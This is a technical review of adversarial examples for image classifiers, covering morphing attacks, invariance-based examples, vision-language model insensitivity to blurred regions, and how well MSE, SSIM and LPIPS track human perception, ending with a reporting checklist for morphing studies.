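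Such networks can still do well on ordinary test images because MNIST contains few digits halfway between two classes. Its images also contain clues that are useful and hard to disturb but don't define the digit. For example, the number of pixels brighter than half the maximum helps to identify an 8 in this dataset.

For morphing between photographs, adversarial training seems to have the opposite effect. Level Set Traversal ended further from the target image on adversarially trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues also cite earlier work that found it hard, for robust networks, to find images that people label differently but that get nearly the same scores. They consider this separate from their own result, which concerns final labels and small changes. Morphing also gets harder because adversarial training aims to keep the label constant within a set distance of the terrier as well as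 the goose. Where it succeeds, no image within that distance of the terrier is labelled "goose".

It is also unclear how far the digit results apply to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, which is an MSE of only 0.0024 over 150,528 values between 0 and 1. A network that kept its label under every change of that size would be too insensitive. But the adversarially trained ImageNet networks in the Level Set Traversal experiment were trained only against changes of up to 4 grey levels per value, an L2 distance of at most 6.1, which is well below 19. Tramèr and colleagues say that the trade-off does not yet show on ImageNet, because no one can train networks to withstand large changes there.

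### Smaller balls, better distances and different training data

The results for networks trained at radii below 0.1 suggest that using smaller balls reduces the problem without removing it. In the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues recommend choosing the radius carefully, but they found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others. One radius for a whole dataset will therefore be too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

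Another option is a distance that matches human judgment better. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, and they prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a programmer could store one example of each class and correctly label any new image by finding the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 for two images with the same label and 1 for two with different labels.

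This standard is very demanding because every photograph of a fish would have to be closer to every other photograph of a fish than to any photograph of a cat. A distance measure could fall far short of it and still give much better balls than pixel differences do, so the proof is not a reason to stop looking for better measures.

Developers can also change the training data. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

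Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a small MNIST network directly on invariance-based examples. They generated 500 of these with the algorithm from the 2020 study and asked ten people to label them. The table gives accuracy on ordinary digits, on perturbation-based examples with changes of up to 0.3, and on invariance-based examples made by hand.

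| Training | Ordinary digits | Perturbation-based | Invariance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance-based | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, then both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the invariance-based examples by 22 percentage points, which is evidence for the trade-off in a different network. Compared with adversarial training, training on both kinds of examples raised accuracy by 13 points on the invariance-based examples and lowered it by 10 points on the perturbation-based ones. Rauter and colleagues calculate that training on both is the best of the options if between 43% and 90% of the attacks are invariance-based. However, the network trained on invariance-based examples did worse on them than the one trained without them.

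The labels also have to come from people. When Rauter and colleagues used the algorithm's labels instead, the normally trained network's accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. They caution that they used one dataset, only 500 training examples and an unstable training procedure. The 99.9% looks high for a small network, since the best MNIST result that Jacobsen and colleagues listed in 2018 was 99.79% accuracy (a 0.21% error rate).

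### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can also give answers that depend little on the picture. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tested six of them, including versions of Qwen and LLaVA. For the question "Is there a spoon in the image?", Zhang used an object detector to look for the spoon, blurred the region it found and asked the question again. If the detector found no clear region, Zhang blurred the whole picture.

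Zhang measures the effect by the change in the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer. If $p(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ with the original picture and $q(w)$ with the blurred one, the score is

$$\sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

A score of 0 means no change. Zhang calls a model insensitive on a question if the score is below 0.05. For a yes-or-no answer, a drop in confidence from 90% to 78% gives a score of about 0.05.

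Across three sets of questions about what a picture shows, the models were insensitive on 40% to 97% of the questions. In a closer test on 200 questions, one model was insensitive on 41.5% when Zhang blurred the part of the picture the question was about, 42% when Zhang covered that part, and 6% when Zhang blurred the whole picture. So the model uses the picture, but often not the part the question is about.

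The information seems to be lost after the part of the model that processes the image. For 83 questions on which one model was insensitive, Zhang trained a simple classifier on each model's internal description of the picture. It could tell blurred pictures from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The most likely first word changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. But detecting a blur is easier than recognising the object behind it, so this does not prove that the description still contained the answer.

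Unlike morphing, this test does not depend on a search for unusual directions, because Zhang applied the same kind of blur whatever the model's weaknesses. In this respect it is closer to the digit study by Tramèr and colleagues. But blurring only removes evidence, while morphing replaces the fish with a cat. A person who can no longer see the spoon clearly might still guess correctly from the plate and fork beside it. Zhang did not ask people whether their answers would change, so the results do not meet the definition of an invariance-based adversarial example.

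A stable answer can also be correct. On questions about whether an object is present, one of the Qwen models was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of questions that blurring affected least, and on none of the fifth it affected most. On a set of questions about basic visual details, the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% for the least affected fifth and 25% for the most affected.

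## How well does MSE track what a person sees?

Take a photograph of a cat, 224 by 224 pixels, and change it in one of these ways:

- Make every pixel 8 grey levels brighter.
- Pick 1% of the pixels at random, about 500 of them, and change each by 81 grey levels.
- Blend in a photograph of a fish at 10% strength, where the two photographs start at an MSE of 0.1.

Each change gives an MSE of about 0.001, the middle of the three usual budgets, but the results look different. The brighter cat looks like the same photograph in slightly stronger light. The 500 altered pixels look like dust, which is easy to see on a plain wall but hard to see in fur. The fish appears as a faint second picture. A black-to-white edge in the fish photograph becomes an edge of about 25 grey levels. These weak edges join into an outline, so a viewer may recognise a fin.

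A large MSE can also be nearly invisible. Suppose the values in a picture have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and neighbouring values have a correlation of $\rho$. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel then gives an MSE of about

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

With a $\sigma$ of 0.2 (51 grey levels) and a correlation of 0.9, the MSE is 0.008, eight times the 0.001 budget, even though almost no one would notice the change. Finer texture has a lower correlation and therefore a higher MSE. Black and white stripes one pixel wide would reach an MSE of 1, the highest possible.

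An attack that minimises MSE will reject a slightly shifted cat, even if the classifier labels it "fish". The attack can therefore fail to get within the budget even when a convincing image exists. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, reproduce two such images from earlier research. A small shift and rotation made a network label a dog "cat" and a horse "truck". The L2 distances were at least 15.83 on 32-by-32-pixel pictures, which is an MSE of at least 0.08, eight times the loosest budget.

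### What the average leaves out

Wang and Bovik trace these failures to four assumptions behind MSE, and they built a pair of pictures to break each one.

The first assumption is that pixel positions don't matter. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves the MSE unchanged. Wang and Bovik added noise to a photograph, then sorted its pixels by brightness and moved the noise along with them. The noise looks much worse in the sorted picture, which has no detail to hide it.

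MSE also does not depend on how the error relates to the original image. Wang and Bovik added the same error pattern to two photographs. The pattern matched the first photograph, so it mainly changed the contrast, but it did far more visible damage to the second. The faint fish resembles the second case because its outlines are unrelated to the cat.

MSE squares each error, which removes its sign, so adding 20 grey levels to every pixel gives the same MSE (0.006) as randomly adding or subtracting 20 at each pixel. The first change only brightens the picture, while the second covers it in grain. GuidedRay moves every value up or down by the same amount, so its images can fall anywhere between these extremes.

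Finally, MSE weights every pixel equally. In one of Wang and Bovik's examples, evenly spread noise is obvious on the smooth skin of a face but barely noticeable in patterned areas, an effect vision researchers call masking. The eye's sensitivity also depends on how fine a pattern is, so two patterns with the same MSE can differ in visibility because one is coarser.

These omissions make the MSE reproducible. Two research groups with the same pair of files will compute the same value, whatever software they use, because there is no patch size or neural network to choose. An overall MSE of $\tau$ also limits what can remain in any part of the picture, since a region covering a fraction $p$ has an MSE of at most $\tau/p$. At a budget of 0.0001, a region of 56 by 56 pixels (one sixteenth of the picture) can have an MSE of at most 0.0016, a typical error of 10 grey levels, so a fish's head of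 that size could remain only as a faint trace.

The guarantee weakens as the region shrinks. A small enough MSE does rule out every visible change, but to guarantee that no value differs by more than 8 grey levels, the MSE would have to be below 0.0000000066.

### Comparing patches instead of pixels

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches, for example 8 by 8 pixels, at the same place in two images. Let $\mu_u$ and $\mu_v$ be the average brightness of patches $u$ and $v$, $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ their standard deviations, and $\sigma_{uv}$ their covariance. The score for the pair is

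$$S(u,v)=\frac{2\mu_u\mu_v+C_1}{\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_u\sigma_v+C_2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{uv}+C_3}{\sigma_u\sigma_v+C_3}.$$

The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast. The third is close to a correlation and is high when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants prevent division by nearly zero. The program slides the patch across the picture and averages the scores. Identical images score 1, and a patch with its pattern reversed can score below 0.

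The formula gives these scores for the opening examples when $C_1=0.01^2$, $C_2=0.03^2$ and $C_3=C_2/2$. Both patches have medium brightness, and the textured one has a standard deviation of 51 grey levels. The fish patch is equally textured and unrelated to the cat.

| Change to the patch | Smooth patch | Textured patch |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 8 grey levels brighter | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| One pixel of 64 changed by 81 grey levels | 0.36 | 0.98 |
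| Fish showing through at 10% strength | 0.69 | 0.99 |

SSIM accounts for masking because its denominator includes the patch's own variance, so the same error lowers the score less in a busy patch. Averaging over the picture can still hide a small fault. With 1% of the pixels changed, about half of the 8 by 8 patches contain no changed pixel and score 1.

Wang and Bovik compared the two measures on altered versions of a photograph of Einstein. The table converts their MSEs to the 0-to-1 scale.

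| Alteration | MSE | SSIM | CW-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter overall | 0.0048 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Contrast stretched | 0.0047 | 0.928 | 0.938 |
| Isolated wrong pixels | 0.0048 | 0.730 | 0.811 |
| Blur | 0.0047 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.0048 | 0.580 | 0.633 |
| Random noise | 0.0048 | 0.576 | 0.814 |
| Slight rotation | 0.0091 | 0.549 | 0.917 |
| Slight shift to the right | 0.0134 | 0.404 | 0.933 |

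The first six pictures have almost the same MSE but visibly differ in quality, and SSIM ranks the two that look best at the top. SSIM fails on the shifted picture, which looks fine but gets the lowest score in the table. CW-SSIM, a later version, corrects this by splitting each picture into small wave patterns and checking whether neighbouring patterns have all moved by the same amount. Wang and Bovik chose these examples to make their case, so the table shows how the measures can fail but can't tell us how often they do.

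### Letting a computer find the worst case

*Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) uses an algorithm to search for the failures. The algorithm starts from a photograph with added noise and finds the pictures with the highest and lowest SSIM at the same MSE. Each step follows the part of the SSIM gradient perpendicular to the MSE gradient, the same kind of projection as in Level Set Traversal, and a small correction then restores the exact MSE. The algorithm then finds the pictures with the highest and lowest MSE at a fixed SSIM.

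If a measure captured quality perfectly, two pictures with the same score would look equally good to viewers. Wang and Simoncelli tested this with ten photographs at ten noise levels, from an MSE of 0.000015 to 0.008. Five people, one of them an author, saw all 200 pairs twice and each time picked the picture that looked better.

At an MSE of 0.00006 (2 grey levels), their choices were no better than chance for either kind of pair. At 0.002 (11 grey levels), all five found the high-SSIM picture clearly better than the low-SSIM picture with the same MSE, but they disagreed about the pairs with equal SSIM. SSIM therefore did better than MSE, though it also failed in some cases. In one pair with equal SSIM, the picture with damage concentrated in small areas looked worse overall than the one with spread-out damage.

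These results give a rough idea of what the usual budgets allow. The 0.0001 budget is just above the level at which viewers saw no difference, and the 0.001 budget is half the level at which every viewer saw a difference. But the search began from evenly spread noise and could stop at a local optimum, so it might miss a change like a single black dot on a white wall, which has a very low MSE but which anyone can see.

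### What people call the picture

In a morphing attack, the main question is whether people see a cat. Sharif and colleagues' test suits this question well. They asked separate groups of people to name what each image showed and compared the answers, because they thought that asking how similar two images are would be ambiguous.

Each of 399 people recruited online labeled 25 images, choosing from ten possible answers. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by about the same amount but designed to mislead people as well. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

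| Images and limit on the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, no value changed by more than 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A team member edited the digits by hand for the third group. For the L2 test, an algorithm started the attack from a picture with either high or low SSIM, always at the same distance from the original. The drop from 89% to 57% therefore comes from how the change was arranged. The drop is also evidence for SSIM, because the algorithm used SSIM to choose the arrangement.

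An L2 distance of 6 on CIFAR-10 is an MSE of 0.012, or a root-mean-square change of 28 grey levels, which is above the loosest limit in common use. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits. Their result shows that an MSE near 0.01 doesn't determine what people see, but they didn't test 0.001. They also stress that published attacks may make changes that are much less visible than the attacks' distance limits allow.

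SSIM can also fail to track what a person sees. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig. The result had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original, while the original with random noise added scored only 0.87. A face takes up a small part of a picture, but people use it to tell who is in the picture. In a morph, a leftover eye or ear could matter just as much to a viewer and barely lower the SSIM.

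Other studies from the time were even less favourable. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which pixel distances of every kind, SSIM and a deep network's features all failed to fit human perception. It also surveys 32 papers, of which 27 used pixel distances in their attacks, and half of those 27 did so because other papers had. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected human ratings of adversarial images and used them to compare fifteen measures that might replace pixel distances.

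### Comparing what a network responds to

Learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, replaces pixel values with the responses of a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compute it as follows:

1. Feed both images to a network trained for some other task, such as naming objects, and record the responses of several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of numbers, one for each kind of pattern the layer detects.
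2. Scale every list to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's at each position, multiply each difference by a weight for that kind of pattern, then square the results and add them up.
4. Average over positions within each layer and add up the layers.

In symbols, with $\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}$ for the scaled list at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$ and $c_l$ for the weights,

$$d(x,x_t)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\bigl\lVert c_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{t,hw})\bigr\rVert_2^2 .$$

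Here $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Each response depends on a neighbourhood of pixels, so the measure can capture edges and textures that a pixel-by-pixel comparison treats as unrelated numbers.

To test it, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments of 64-by-64-pixel image patches. In most trials, people saw an original patch and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the typical faults of neural networks. Other patches came from real programs that sharpen, colour or enlarge pictures.

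A measure earns credit for each person who agrees with it. If four of five people prefer the first version, a measure that also prefers it scores 80%. These are the averages over six test sets, before any adjustment to human judgments:

| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| L2 distance (same ranking as MSE) | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| FSIM, a related measure | 63.8% |
| VGG features | 67.0% |
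| SqueezeNet features | 68.6% |
| AlexNet features | 68.9% |
| One person with another | 73.9% |

MSE does much better than guessing, which would score 50%. AlexNet's features close about half of the gap between MSE and a human judge. A measure can score higher than the human judge's 73.9%. When people split four to one, one person agrees with another only 68% of the time, but a measure that always picks the majority's choice scores 80%.

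SSIM has no advantage over MSE here, which seems to contradict Wang and Simoncelli's experiment. Zhang and colleagues point out that SSIM was not meant for images with geometric distortions, and their test includes many. Wang and Simoncelli also used images optimised to make MSE and SSIM disagree, whereas the two measures disagree less on most pairs in an ordinary collection.

Adjusting the weights $c_l$ to fit the human judgments helped by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the pictures from real programs. Retraining the whole network on the judgments worked better than this on the artificial distortions but carried over less well to the real programs, so a flexible measure can evidently learn the peculiarities of its test set.

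Zhang and colleagues also found that networks better at recognising objects tend to match human judgments better. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later evidence against this, in which more accurate classifiers gave worse perceptual features. Its proposed measure, based on predicting pixels linearly from their neighbours, agreed with people more often than a multi-scale version of SSIM in every category of Zhang and colleagues' data.

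In the Level Set Traversal results, morphs from the two adversarially trained networks had nearly the same SSIM, but LPIPS was almost four times as high for DeiT-S as for ResNet-50. LPIPS fits better with the clearer traces of the source image that Balasubramanian and colleagues saw with DeiT-S, though this is only one comparison of averages.

### Attacks and defences that use LPIPS

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, put a limit on LPIPS instead of on pixel differences. Their strongest attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, looks for an image $\tilde{x}$ that maximises

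$$\text{(highest wrong score}-\text{correct score)}-\lambda\max\bigl(0,\;d(\tilde x,x)-\epsilon\bigr).$$

The penalty is zero while $\tilde x$ is within LPIPS distance $\epsilon$ of the original image $x$ and grows steadily beyond that. The attack adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds a misclassified image within that distance.

The researchers first checked whether LPIPS predicts what people notice in adversarial images. Online participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same. The researchers collected 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, made with seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. For comparison, participants called identical pairs "different" 4.1% of the time.

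The correlation between the average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, and the share of "different" answers was 0.94, higher than for L2 distance or SSIM. Because it compares averages for whole attacks, this result shows that LPIPS can be used to rank attacks by their general visibility, but not to predict whether a viewer will notice a change in a particular picture. This distinction may partly explain why the 2019 behavioural study was so much more negative about network features.

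The matching defence, Perceptual Adversarial Training, trains a classifier on the most damaging images it can find within an LPIPS limit. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The middle column counts an image only if the classifier still labelled it correctly under each of five attacks: L2, L-infinity, bending the image, changing its colours and altering its JPEG data.

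| Training | Ordinary images | All five attacks | Lagrangian Perceptual Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity changes | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 changes | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Against LPIPS changes | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The classifier trained with LPIPS withstood all five attacks on nearly three times as many images as the next best classifier, although its training included none of those attacks. This is good evidence that LPIPS covers a wider range of subtle changes than any one pixel distance. Training with LPIPS lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 16.5 percentage points, however, and the classifier still failed almost completely against the strongest perceptual attack.

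These perceptual attacks only need a wrong label, so the results don't show how close to the cat an image labelled "fish" could get. An attacker with gradients could adapt the method by replacing the first part of the formula with the score for "fish" minus the highest other score. A label-only attacker can also compute LPIPS without querying the classifier, since it requires only the two images and the attacker's own network. But most label-only attacks use the fact that images at equal L2 distance from the target form a sphere. Images at equal LPIPS distance don't form such a simple shape, so the attacker would have to redesign the steps.

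### Fooling the measure

LPIPS uses a neural network, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the classifiers under attack. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines changes too small for people to see that reverse a metric's ranking of which of two images is closer to a third. An attack that minimises LPIPS directly might therefore find images that score well but look wrong to people.

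MSE is much harder to manipulate in this way. The RMSE is a true distance, so by the triangle inequality, a disturbance with an RMSE of 1 grey level can change an image's RMSE to the target by at most 1 grey level. A tiny disturbance can change which of two images is closer to the target only if they were almost equally close already. If the MSE is zero, the images are identical, whereas a network may respond in nearly the same way to two different images. A low LPIPS is most convincing when the attack did not optimise it and the network that computes it is unlike the classifier under attack.

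Zhang and colleagues tested LPIPS on distorted image patches, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on adversarial perturbations. Both found that it predicted people's answers better than MSE did. Morphs differ from these distortions because what remains in a morph is part of another recognisable picture. LPIPS may therefore not rank two faint fish in the order a viewer would, even though it performs well on noise and blur.

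Recent work still relies on people for this kind of judgment. *TRIG* (2026), a study of how realistic the textures in generated pictures look, asks people to choose between two images because they apply rating scales inconsistently. It includes images from eight generators and two sets of real photographs. A strong preference for one real set over the other would reveal careless or biased judging. The study concerns realism rather than closeness to a target, so it can't settle whether MSE or LPIPS is better for morphs, but a morphing study could use the same kind of check.

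### What to report for a morphing attack

No single number answers all the questions about a morph, but a few inexpensive additions to the MSE would cover most of them.

1. Report the MSE for every pair, computed from the saved image files with pixel values from 0 to 1. Anyone can check this number, and the saved file is what viewers see and what an online classifier receives.
2. Report the highest MSE in any window of, say, 28 by 28 pixels. Such a window covers 1/64 of the picture, so at an overall MSE of 0.001 its own MSE could be as high as 0.064, or 65 grey levels. The extra eyes and cat ears that HopSkipJumpAttack left behind would show up here.
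3. Add SSIM and LPIPS, and state the patch size, the network, the weights and the exact formula. Laidlaw and colleagues take a square root that Zhang and colleagues do not, so with equal weights, a distance of 0.5 in one paper is 0.25 in the other. The attack should not have minimised either measure, and the LPIPS network should differ from the attacked classifier.
4. Make two comparison images for each morph with the same MSE to the target, one by adding random noise to the target image and one by blending in some of the source image. The blend doesn't need to keep the source label, because it is only for viewers. If people see the cat no more clearly in the morph than in the blend, the attack has not improved on blending at that MSE.
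5. Ask separate groups of people to name what they see in the target images, the morphs and the comparison images, and let them answer "more than one thing". This tests directly whether the morph looks like a cat. The groups have to be separate because a viewer who has already seen the fish will look for it.
6. Run a same-or-different test on the morph and the target image, and include some identical pairs. People may correctly name the cat and still notice a faint fin, which the naming test would miss. The identical pairs show how often people report a difference that isn't there.
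7. Print a random selection of morphs at full size, along with those that have the highest MSE. Label-only searches stall on a minority of pairs, and a few hand-picked successes would hide them.
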